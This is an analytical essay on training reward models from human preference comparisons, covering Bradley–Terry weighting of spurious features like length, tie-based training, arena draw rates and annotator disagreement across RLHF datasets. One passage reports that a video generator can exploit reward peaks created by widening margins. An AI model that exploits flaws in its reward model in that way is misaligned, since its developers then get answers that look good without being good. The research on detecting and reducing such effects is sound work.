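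Bradley–Terry training can fit these choices exactly. When the features agree, the margin is the sum of the two weights, and a 90% win rate requires a margin of $\log 9$, or 2.20. When they conflict, the margin is the accuracy weight minus the length weight, and a 70% win rate requires a margin of 0.85. The weights are therefore 1.52 for accuracy and 0.67 for length.

A hundred thousand comparisons in the same proportions would give more precise estimates of the same two weights, but they would not remove the weight on length. That weight does no harm as long as longer answers remain more accurate. But if users start to see answers that are one unit more accurate and three units shorter than their rivals, their margin is about −0.5, and the model prefers the worse answer.

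Moya and colleagues derive a general formula for the weights when margins are small. For two features and a reward model, it gives

$$w_{\text{length}} = \frac{2\,(v_a\,\mu_l - c\,\mu_a)}{v_a v_l - c^2}.$$

Here $\mu_a$ and $\mu_l$ are the winner's average lead in accuracy and in length, $v_a$ and $v_l$ are the average squared differences, and $c$ is the average product of the two differences. The paper calls the term with $\mu_l$ mean bias, meaning that winners tend to be longer. The term with $c$ is leakage, which arises because accuracy and length go together and training divides the credit between them. In the example, $\mu_l$ is 0.56 and $c\,\mu_a$ is 0.43, so the difference is positive and length gets a positive weight.

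The paper's theorem is that either channel alone "generically" produces a spurious weight, but the two terms cancel whenever labels follow a Bradley–Terry model on core features that the reward model can measure perfectly. For example, if annotators had chosen the more accurate response in 86% of both kinds of comparison, winners would still be longer on average, but the margin would have to be 1.82 in both cases and the weight on length would be exactly zero. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, the authors' forum post about the work, says that models learn spurious features even from correct labels and unlimited data, which is too strong for this case.

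Real training probably rarely meets those conditions. A reward model measures quality only imperfectly, so length can help predict it, and length also influences some annotators. Training also stops early. The first step changes each weight in proportion to the winner's average lead in that feature, so length gains weight that later steps have to remove.

### What a tied pair penalises

If we now add a pair whose responses are equally accurate but differ in length by one unit, the model gives it a margin of 0.67. A label for the longer response pushes the weight on length up with strength 0.34, and a label for the shorter one pushes it down with strength 0.66, so on average the weight goes down. The pair does not directly change the weight on accuracy, because its responses are equally accurate.

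The table shows the weights that fit the 100 comparisons plus different numbers of such ties. The last column gives the margin of the answer that is one unit more accurate and three units shorter.

| Ties added | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Margin of the accurate, short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.52 | 0.67 | −0.50 |
| 25 | 1.60 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1.71 | 0.19 | 1.13 |

The weight on accuracy rises because the model no longer uses length to explain some of the preferences. A model without length as a feature would give accuracy a weight of 1.82, and the ties move the weight towards that value. Moya and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation with five core and five spurious features. With enough ties, the core weights moved about 80% of the way to the values they would have had without the spurious features.

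For the simplest case, the paper gives a limit on how much spurious weight remains. If $\alpha$ is the share of ordinary comparisons in the training data, the weight shrinks to at most

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda}{\alpha\lambda+(1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

of its former size, where $\lambda$ is the average squared difference in a spurious feature between ordinary responses and $\sigma^2$ is the same quantity for the ties. With 30% ties, the factor is 0.70 if tied responses differ as much as ordinary ones do, and 0.32 if $\sigma^2$ is five times as large. If they don't differ at all, it is 1 and the ties do nothing. So the contrast within each tie matters as well as the number of ties.

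A developer who knows that length is the problem could instead collect comparisons in which the better response is shorter. According to the forum post, each such comparison counters the preference for length more than a tie does. However, collecting them requires identifying the feature in advance, and too many would make the model penalize length. Ties stop changing a feature's weight once it reaches zero, and they affect any feature on which the tied responses differ, including ones nobody has thought of.

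### The assumptions

The proofs assume that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, which isn't true of a neural network. They also assume small margins, because they replace the curve $\sigma(m)$ with the straight line $\tfrac12+\tfrac m4$. The line is off by 0.02 at a margin of 1 and by 0.12 at a margin of 2. In the example above, where margins reach 2.2, the formula correctly gives length a positive weight, but the weight is 0.40 instead of 0.67.

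Tied responses must also be equal in quality. If they differ slightly, the random labels penalise the core features too. Moya and colleagues calculate this extra penalty as $(1-\alpha)\tau^2/\alpha$, where $\tau^2$ is the average squared difference in a core feature between tied responses. For ordinary pairs, this average is 1. With 30% ties, a $\tau^2$ of 0.1 adds a negligible 4% to the curvature that limits the core weights. If tied responses differed in quality as much as ordinary pairs do, the penalty would add 43%.

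Adding ties also changes how the core and spurious weights affect one another, and the last condition is that this change doesn't strengthen the pull towards the spurious features. This holds automatically when core and spurious features are uncorrelated, but is otherwise an assumption of the proof.

### Neural networks and hotel choices

To test whether the effect holds without a linear score, Moya and colleagues generated responses with a hidden quality, ten noisy core features, and a set of spurious features that included one with very little noise. A random network then mixed all the features so that the model in training could not read any of them separately. This set-up encourages the model to rely on the spurious features, since they predict quality better than the core ones do.

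Without ties, the trained network ranked only about 25% of pairs correctly when the spurious correlations were reversed, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy stayed at about that level as the data grew from 2,000 to 128,000 comparisons. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70%, but only with tens of thousands of training pairs. The network still relied somewhat on the spurious features. Its accuracy was about 45 points higher on pairs where those features agreed with quality than on pairs where they opposed it, compared with a gap of about 70 points without ties.

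The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 5,000 invented choices between two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other details, such as street number, building age and lobby size, did not affect quality but correlated with it almost perfectly in the training data. Moya and colleagues trained the model with DPO and tested it on choices where the seven details still correlated with quality, where they were random, and where they pointed to the worse hotel.

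In the tie-trained versions, 30% of the data were pairs of hotels of nearly equal quality. In "informative" ties, one hotel, picked at random, had the best values for all seven details and the other had the worst. In "uninformative" ties, the details followed the tiny remaining difference in quality, as in the ordinary data.

| Training data | Details follow quality | Details random | Details reversed |
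|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Uninformative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| One informative tie in ten | 90.8% | 84.1% | 81.7% |
| Informative ties only | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Ties helped, and they barely reduced performance on familiar data. The contrast within the tied pairs mattered mainly in the reversed test, where it raised the score by ten points. When the details were random, the uninformative ties did nearly as well.

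The model with informative ties did better on reversed details than on random ones, possibly because it still gave the details a small weight. In the reversed test, hotels of similar quality also have similar details, so a small weight rarely makes the model choose the worse hotel. When the details are random, hotels of similar quality can have very different lobby sizes, and even a small weight on that difference can lead to the wrong choice.

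The tie-trained models also saw about 2,100 more pairs than the baseline. The forum post addresses this by reporting that more ordinary data did not improve the neural network, and that the two kinds of tie gave different results with equal amounts of data. Both points are fair, but adding 2,100 ordinary hotel choices to the baseline would have been an easy way to settle whether the extra data mattered.

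In a separate series with five runs per setting, making just 10% of the data ties raised accuracy on reversed details by 11.4 points, from 64.1% to 75.5%. Raising the share of ties to 50% added only another 10.9 points.

### Choosing which ties to add

Ties with a margin of zero have no effect on training, so a developer with many ties would want to know which ones are worth the computation. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya et al., October 2026) trains a model on ordinary comparisons alone, uses it to rank the ties, and then trains a new model from scratch on the comparisons plus the top-ranked ties.

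One ranking orders ties by their predicted influence, which is how much adding each tie with a small weight would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. Reliance is measured as the average square of the part of the margin that comes from those features. A tie's influence depends on how strongly and in what direction it moves the model, after accounting for how much the rest of the training data limits that change. Some ties have a negative influence and would increase the reliance. In a linear model, where the calculation is exact, the predictions had a relative error of 4.2% and the right sign for 99.8% of ties.

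Computing predicted influence for a language model takes a lot of compute. Ranking ties by the size of the margin alone takes less. If spurious features differ within ties in the same pattern as within ordinary pairs, the expected benefit of a tie with margin $m$ is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$. The expected benefit of a tie with a margin of 2 is then about twelve times that of a tie with a margin of 0.5.

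They tested this on a new version of the hotel task and on a safety dataset in which they had put more emojis in the safe response than in the unsafe one. The table gives accuracy when the correlation is reversed, after adding 500 of 2,000 available ties to 5,000 comparisons. Qwen3-4B is a larger model from Alibaba.

| Model and task | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
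| Llama-3.2-1B, hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, hotels | 27.2% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, emojis | 63.4% | 71.1% |

Without ties, Llama scored 30.5% on this hotel task, so the figures aren't comparable with the 64% baseline above. On Llama, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones for hotels, but 500 were needed to do so for emojis. In the scrambled-network experiment, 500 selected ties beat 1,500 random ones. The ranking that needs less compute did about as well as predicted influence on Llama's hotels and better on its emojis. The Qwen results come from a single run and are erratic, with hotel accuracy falling from 55.7% to 46.0% when selected ties increased from 300 to 400.

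High accuracy on reversed correlations can be misleading, because a model that had learned to penalize new buildings would also do well there, so the researchers also tested with random details. Selection still scored higher on Llama's hotels, with 92.9% against 85.7% for 500 ties.

Adding ties after a model had finished preference training worked less well than training a new model with them. The hotel model that was trained further on all 2,000 ties reached 86.9% on random details, but its margins on held-out ties grew, so the details still affected its scores. A new model trained on the same data reached 95.8%, and its margins on held-out ties were close to zero. On the emoji task, however, training a new model with every tie lowered accuracy on familiar data from 96.1% to 92.6%.

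### Judges who are wrong about equality

In all these experiments, the researchers either knew the true quality of the responses or changed only details that could not affect it. Readers of the forum post objected that developers seldom know this. One asked how the method would help when answers look better to a fallible judge than they are, since the same judge has to decide which answers are equal.

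The authors replied that tie training addresses models that learn the wrong features from correct labels, and that it doesn't correct labels or identify pairs of equal quality. The reader then suggested a more realistic case, in which judgments from a quick look correlate 0.8 with true quality and those from a careful look correlate 0.95. A developer could label most of the data by quick looks and use careful looks to find ties. The authors agreed that these ties would reduce the weight on features that impress only a hurried judge, but the ties could not correct the careful judge's own mistakes.

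In the two-feature example, those mistakes make the model rely more on length. Suppose the data gains 25 pairs in which one response is more accurate and the other is longer, and the judge wrongly calls them ties because of the length. These ties imply that a unit of length makes up for a unit of accuracy, so the weight on accuracy falls from 1.52 to 1.28 and the weight on length rises from 0.67 to 0.92. If the same judge had to pick a winner and took the longer response each time, the weight on length would rise to 1.50. This supports an argument in the forum post against asking judges for slight preferences between nearly equal responses, where spurious features are most likely to decide the answer.

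Selecting ties by margin adds a risk when people supply the labels. A large margin on a tie may mean that the model relies on a spurious feature, or that it has detected a real difference the annotator missed. The controlled experiments ruled out the second possibility, but a developer using human ties would have to check for it.

Equal pairs may also be hard to collect. The paper suggests giving annotators a tie button and keeping the pairs that some companies now throw away. It also suggests asking a language model to change a response in many ways without changing its quality, and having annotators verify the result.

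*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) avoids the search. It takes two answers to one question and labels them a tie for an unrelated question that neither addresses. If a reward model has learned to score bullet points highly, these pairs train it to do so only when the content is relevant. A related method, RRM, builds ties similarly, and Moya and colleagues caution that their theory doesn't cover it. Two answers written for another question generally differ in core content too, so the tie also affects the core weights.

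### What the word "tied" leaves out

The consensus ranking "A, B | C" ties A and B but doesn't show whether B is a paraphrase of A at the same length or contains the same facts in twice as many words. The longer version is much more useful for tie training than the paraphrase, which is almost no use. To find the useful ties, a developer has to check the responses, or at least the margins a trained model gives them.

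Whether to label a pair as a tie also depends on the votes. The optimal bucket order ties the earlier pair, which had six votes for A, two for B and two ties, although those votes support a margin of 0.85. If the developer enters the pair as a tie, training pushes both the margin and the weight on whatever made six people prefer A towards zero.

A tie caused by a split vote is harder to spot. Suppose half the annotators like worked examples in an explanation and half find them clutter. The pair is labeled a tie, and its responses differ sharply in one visible feature, so it resembles the pairs that tie training relies on. The shrinkage formula applies to any feature in which tied responses differ, whether or not people care about it. With 30% ties and five times the usual contrast, the preference for worked examples could keep as little as a third of its weight.

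This may do little harm when the model has no information about who is asking, because an even split already favours a margin of zero. The harm is greater when the prompt reveals the type of user. Suppose 90% of beginners want the examples and 90% of experts don't. A model trained on prompts that reveal the user's type can learn a margin of 2.20 in favour of the examples for beginners and the same margin against them for experts. If the developer pools the votes, finds an even split, and adds one tie with a random winner for each ordinary comparison of this kind, the average label for beginners drops from 0.9 to 0.7 and their margin from 2.20 to 0.85. The experts' margin shrinks equally. Before adding a level pair as a tie, the developer would therefore need to check for a split vote, using repeated labels or a breakdown of the votes by type of user.

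## Tied labels in real preference data

A developer can check whether a tied pair reflects a split vote only if annotators could record ties and the dataset keeps each person's answer. Many preference datasets don't meet both conditions.

### The answers on offer and the fate of ties

Christiano and colleagues gave contractors separate "tie" and "can't tell" buttons and instructions for judging each robot. For a task in which a robot balances a pendulum, they told contractors to expect many ties where the pendulum had fallen and many "can't tells" where it was off the screen. A tie on this task therefore often meant that both attempts had failed. This does not harm training as long as other pairs compare a fallen pendulum with an upright one. For some other robots, the instructions included a tiebreaker. If two robots had moved about equally far to the right, the one with the higher centre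 won. The number of ties thus depended partly on how the researchers wrote the instructions.

According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the interface for InstructGPT's rankings encouraged annotators to tie responses of similar quality, but the researchers dropped the ties when they trained the reward model. Dropping ties loses less information in a ranking than in isolated pairs. If two of seven responses tie, 20 of the 21 comparisons remain, and the model still learns how each of the two compares with the other five.

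The instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluation required annotators to mark two outputs as tied when they were untruthful or harmful in different ways and it was unclear which would do more harm. Such a tie is closer to "can't tell" than to "equally good", but it produces the same label. The annotators also rated each output from 1 to 7 before ranking, so the ratings could be used to separate ties between good responses from ties between bad ones, but the reward model's loss used only the comparisons.

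*WebGPT* (2021) describes an OpenAI model that answers questions using a web browser. Annotators compared answers on a five-point scale with "Equally good" in the middle, which the researchers converted to a label of 0.5. They also merged "much better" with "better", so the reward model learned from three outcomes. A comparison took about ten minutes on average, compared with three to five seconds for a pair of Christiano and colleagues' clips. Someone who studies two answers for ten minutes will notice smaller differences than someone who decides in seconds, so a tie should be stronger evidence that the answers are equally good.

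*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a four-level preference scale, from "significantly better" down to "marginally better", with no tie option. Meta trained on the top two levels and discarded the rest as pairs of similar responses. An annotator who saw no difference presumably picked "marginally better" for one side, so the filter probably removed most of the arbitrary choices that annotators made because they couldn't mark a tie. It also removed small but real preferences, which the labels don't distinguish from arbitrary choices.

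*SoliReward* (2025) argues that training a video reward model only on wins and losses keeps widening the score margins, which creates peaks in the reward that a video generator can exploit. Its more recent reward model therefore keeps tied pairs and gives them a target of 0.5. The quality labels are binary, and the tie loss penalises any score difference between two positive samples. These labels have the same weakness as the two-group scale discussed under Kemeny's rule, since two clips can both pass and still differ in quality. Pulling their scores together may protect against exploitation, but it also trains the model to score good clips alike even when one is better.

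| Project | Answers offered | Use of ties in training |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | either clip, tie, can't tell | half label; "can't tell" left out |
| InstructGPT | ranking of 4–9 responses, ties encouraged | dropped |
| *WebGPT* | five-point scale with "Equally good" | half label |
| Llama 3 | four strengths of preference, no tie | no ties; weak preferences dropped |
| *SoliReward* | binary quality labels; near-identical samples count as ties | half label |

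### How often people call a tie

Training papers seldom publish the share of ties. The clearest figures come from arenas, websites where a user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known one. Users who can't choose may continue the conversation until they prefer one model, or press "tie" or "both are bad". Conversations average 1.3 turns, so at least 70% end after the first.

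An arena user judges answers to her own question by her own standards, so her ties resemble a voter's ties more than most annotators' do. But because each battle has only one voter, arena data can't show whether other people would have disagreed about the same two answers.

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed three sets of arena battles: 106,000 between text models, 24,000 between search assistants and 30,000 between models that read images. Roughly 30–40% of the battles in each set were draws.

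These rates put a lower limit on the Rao–Kupper tie parameter $\theta$ for language-model responses. Under that model, ties are most common between equally good responses, so the tie rate for such responses must be at least the average over all pairs. An average of 35% means that $\theta$ is at least 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the typewriter ribbons. At 2.1, Bradley–Terry training on forced choices would learn a margin of 0.89 where the true margin is 1. This shrinkage is modest, unless the true $\theta$ is much higher than the lower limit.

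Tie rates also depend on who is judging. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* used two language models to look for ties in the same dataset of more than 160,000 human-labelled pairs. Llama marked 847 pairs as ties (about 0.5%) and Qwen marked 3,553 (about 2.2%). The fourfold difference therefore comes entirely from the labellers, and the paper suggests that Qwen's criteria were less strict. A value of $\theta$ fitted to one group of annotators may not suit another.

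### Draws between models and ties between responses

Arenas use votes to rate models, and their rating systems usually treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally good. Tang and colleagues tested this assumption with four rating systems, including Elo and an online version of Bradley–Terry. For each battle in order, they predicted the outcome from the current ratings and then updated the ratings. In one version, they left the ratings unchanged after a draw but still counted draws when measuring accuracy.

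Skipping rating updates for draws improved predictions in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, and 0.7% and 0.5% for the other two systems. Elo's accuracy on the image battles rose from 42.8% to 45.1%, and Bradley–Terry's on the search battles rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from having fewer updates. The improvements are small and the predictions are still weak, but the results suggest that updating on draws made predictions slightly worse.

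To find out what draws do depend on, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity on scales from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. If the usual rate is 35%, the rate on the easiest prompts is about 48%. Most models can answer an easy question, and an objective question often has only one right answer.

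The closeness of the two models' ratings, by contrast, barely affected how often they drew. Draws were slightly rarer only in the tenth of battles with the largest rating differences, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate. Tang and colleagues see this as further evidence that draws reflect the prompt and not the models. But the classical tie models also predict a small effect, which weakens this evidence. If equally rated models draw 35% of the time, Davidson's model predicts 32% for models 174 Elo points apart (a margin of 1), a ratio of 0.92. Ratings are also an imprecise way to test what a draw means, because they only weakly indicate how close two particular answers are.

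The prompt result is more useful for reward modelling. Suppose model X beats model Y in 70% of battles on hard prompts, and every battle on an easy prompt ends in a draw because both answers are right. On hard prompts alone, X's margin is 0.85. If half of the prompts are easy and draws count as half a win, X scores 60% and its margin falls to 0.41. The draws distort the comparison because adding easy prompts lowers the margin without any change in either model.

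The tie is accurate, though, for the two answers to an easy question. If both name the right capital city and one adds a paragraph of padding that the user doesn't mind, the correct margin is zero. A reward model scores responses, so it can learn from the tie that the padding shouldn't raise the score. A reward-model developer would therefore be wrong to drop ties, even though an arena using the same votes might be right to ignore them.

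The result also supports giving each kind of prompt its own tie parameter in Davidson's model. But the draw study uses a single code for all draws, whereas Chatbot Arena has separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". On hard prompts, many draws may be shared failures, and a tie parameter would not distinguish them from shared successes.

### Agreed ties and real disagreement

Datasets with several labels per pair can reveal disagreement between annotators. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels from two such datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs, each labeled by four annotators who could call a tie or prefer one response slightly or significantly. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, each labeled by three to five annotators who scored each response separately from 1 to 5. A tie in HelpSteer2 is therefore two equal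 scores from an annotator who may not have meant to judge the responses equally good.

The researchers compared four groups of pairs:

- **Agreed preference:** no annotator preferred the response that the majority rejected.
- **Agreed tie:** most annotators called a tie.
- **Diverging:** annotators preferred opposite responses, and at least one preference was more than slight.
- **Substantially diverging:** each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

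Diverging pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, and those with more than slight preferences made up 11% and 15%. Leaving out the slight preferences is a sensible precaution, since two indifferent people may express opposite slight preferences just by guessing.

The researchers read samples of diverging pairs to find the causes. The figures add up to more than 100% because a pair could have several causes.

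| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to different readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
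| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

Length is first on the list in both datasets. It evidently isn't a spurious feature for these annotators, because some want detail and others want a short answer. When such pairs divide annotators evenly, a developer could mistake the split votes for useful ties in tie training.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotator error. The causes in the table are plausible, but the researchers inferred them from the text instead of asking the annotators, and they agreed only moderately about which causes applied. The amount of disagreement doesn't show whether preference or error caused it either. If each annotator independently picked the better response 90% of the time, four of them would still contradict one another on 34% of pairs. Xu and colleagues note that separating error from genuine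 variation remains difficult, even when annotators explain their choices.

### How reward models treat the groups

Ideally, a reward model would give a large margin to pairs where annotators agree on a preference and a margin near zero to pairs where they agree on a tie. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly several models favoured one response. For Bradley–Terry models, they averaged the predicted probability that the higher-scoring response wins. This probability has a minimum of 0.5, which occurs when a model scores both responses equally.

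| Bradley–Terry reward model | Test data | Agreed preferences | Agreed ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | MultiPref | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Trained on majority labels | MultiPref | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Trained on every label | MultiPref | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Trained on majority labels | HelpSteer2 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Trained on every label | HelpSteer2 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

All five models predicted weaker preferences for pairs that most annotators had called ties, but none came close to predicting indifference. For these pairs, Skywork, a large public reward model, predicted on average that 76% of people would favour one response. Training on every label instead of the majority label moved the predictions for ties closer to 50%, but it also weakened the predicted preferences where annotators agreed that one response was better.

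The next table adds the divided pairs. The first numeric column gives the average score difference for a model trained to predict HelpSteer2's scores directly, using the combined score for each response. The other columns show how often a language model judge picked a winner when it was also allowed to call a tie.

| Group of pairs | Score difference, HelpSteer2 | Judge names a winner, MultiPref | Judge names a winner, HelpSteer2 |
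|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 1.57 | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed tie | 0.86 | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging | 1.22 | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Substantially diverging | 1.34 | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge was as decisive about diverging pairs as about agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues say the same of the reward models, but this slightly overstates the result for the model in this table. Its average reward difference on diverging pairs is halfway between its averages for agreed preferences and agreed ties.

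A large margin on a diverging pair can be correct. A pair counts as diverging if even one of four annotators dissents, and if three quarters of users really prefer A, the correct Bradley–Terry margin is 1.10. A large margin is wrong when annotators split evenly, but the averages don't separate even splits from lopsided ones.

The results rule out using small margins to find divided pairs, even though a Bradley–Terry model in theory represents disagreement by shrinking the margin. The researchers tested this with AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen divided pair above a randomly chosen agreed one. Detectors based on small margins scored between 0.40 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

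Models that predict a range of opinions did better. One gives each response an average reward and a spread, and predicts a tie when an annotator's two rewards differ by less than 0.5. This rule is the Rao–Kupper threshold with a different error distribution. Trained on all the labels, including ties and strengths of preference, the model reached 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2 while predicting preferences about as accurately as ordinary models. Another model, which predicts how annotators' scores are distributed from 1 to 5, reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. Even this model would put the pairs in the wrong order about a third of the time, so it can flag pairs for review but can't replace asking several people.

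### What the interface does to agreement

Researchers often report how often annotators agree, and the figures look similar. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who produced none of the training data agreed 77.3% of the time. WebGPT's annotators agreed 73% of the time. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports 72% agreement.

These projects counted ties differently. When measuring agreement between labellers and researchers, the summarisation paper left out any comparison in which either was indifferent. WebGPT counted a tie against a preference as half an agreement. The choice affects the reported agreement even when annotators answer at random. If two annotators each give 30% ties and split the rest evenly between A and B, they agree 50% of the time when ties are left out, 54.5% when a tie against a preference counts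 as half, and 33.5% when only identical answers count. Adding a tie option can therefore raise or lower the reported agreement without changing how well people judge.

Agreement also depends on how similar the responses are. In the summarisation project, it ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons, which were between two samples from the same model, to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports significant disagreement even between labellers who understood the task similarly and tried to be consistent. Labellers would use a tie option most on pairs of similar responses, so a project that discards tied pairs will measure agreement on an easier set.

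In the summarisation project, taking the most common answer from three labellers raised their agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Random mistakes could produce a similar increase. If labellers and researchers each independently picked the better summary 83% of the time, any two people would agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three would agree with a researcher 78% of the time. But the same two figures would appear if nobody made a mistake and 83% of people firmly preferred the same summary. The theorem on forced choices implies that one answer per person can't distinguish these cases.

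Chiang and colleagues had experts relabel 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and each of two weaker models. The experts spent three to five minutes on each battle and checked facts with a search engine. Two experts agreed with each other 89.8% of the time when the opponent was Llama-2-13B and 79.4% when it was GPT-3.5-Turbo. Agreement between arena users and experts ranged from 72.8% to 83.1%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between experts to prompts without a single right answer, and most of the additional gap to users who overlooked factual errors. More time can help users catch those errors, but it won't resolve disagreements that come from differences in taste.

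There is less evidence about letting annotators opt out of a comparison. WebGPT's annotators could at first skip a comparison by flagging the question as senseless or one that shouldn't be answered. The researchers later removed the flags because they thought annotators were overusing them. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to avoid "can't tell" unless they were truly confused. Both cases suggest that researchers worry about annotators opting out to avoid effort, but neither measures whether the skipped comparisons would have produced useful labels.

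No published study of language-model preferences seems to have randomly assigned annotators to interfaces with and without a tie button, or to one with separate buttons for "equally good", "both bad" and "can't tell". Without such a study, we can't tell how many of an arena's draws would become random picks if annotators had to pick a winner, or how many would become consistent votes for the longer answer.

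Published datasets can also hide disagreement between annotators. Xu and colleagues point out that major public preference datasets have either one annotator per example or a single combined label. HelpSteer2's original release left out the pairs with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues had to restore them for their analysis. A developer may find no split votes in such a dataset because they have already been removed.

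However, researchers could use the individual labels that Zhang and colleagues released to measure how often Kemeny's rule and the majority of strict votes give different labels. With four annotators, the rule gives a tie instead of the majority's label only when one annotator has a preference and three call a tie. When the votes are two for A, one for B and one tie, or two for A and two ties, a tie and a win for A are equally good under the rule. Counting these patterns in MultiPref would need no new annotation.
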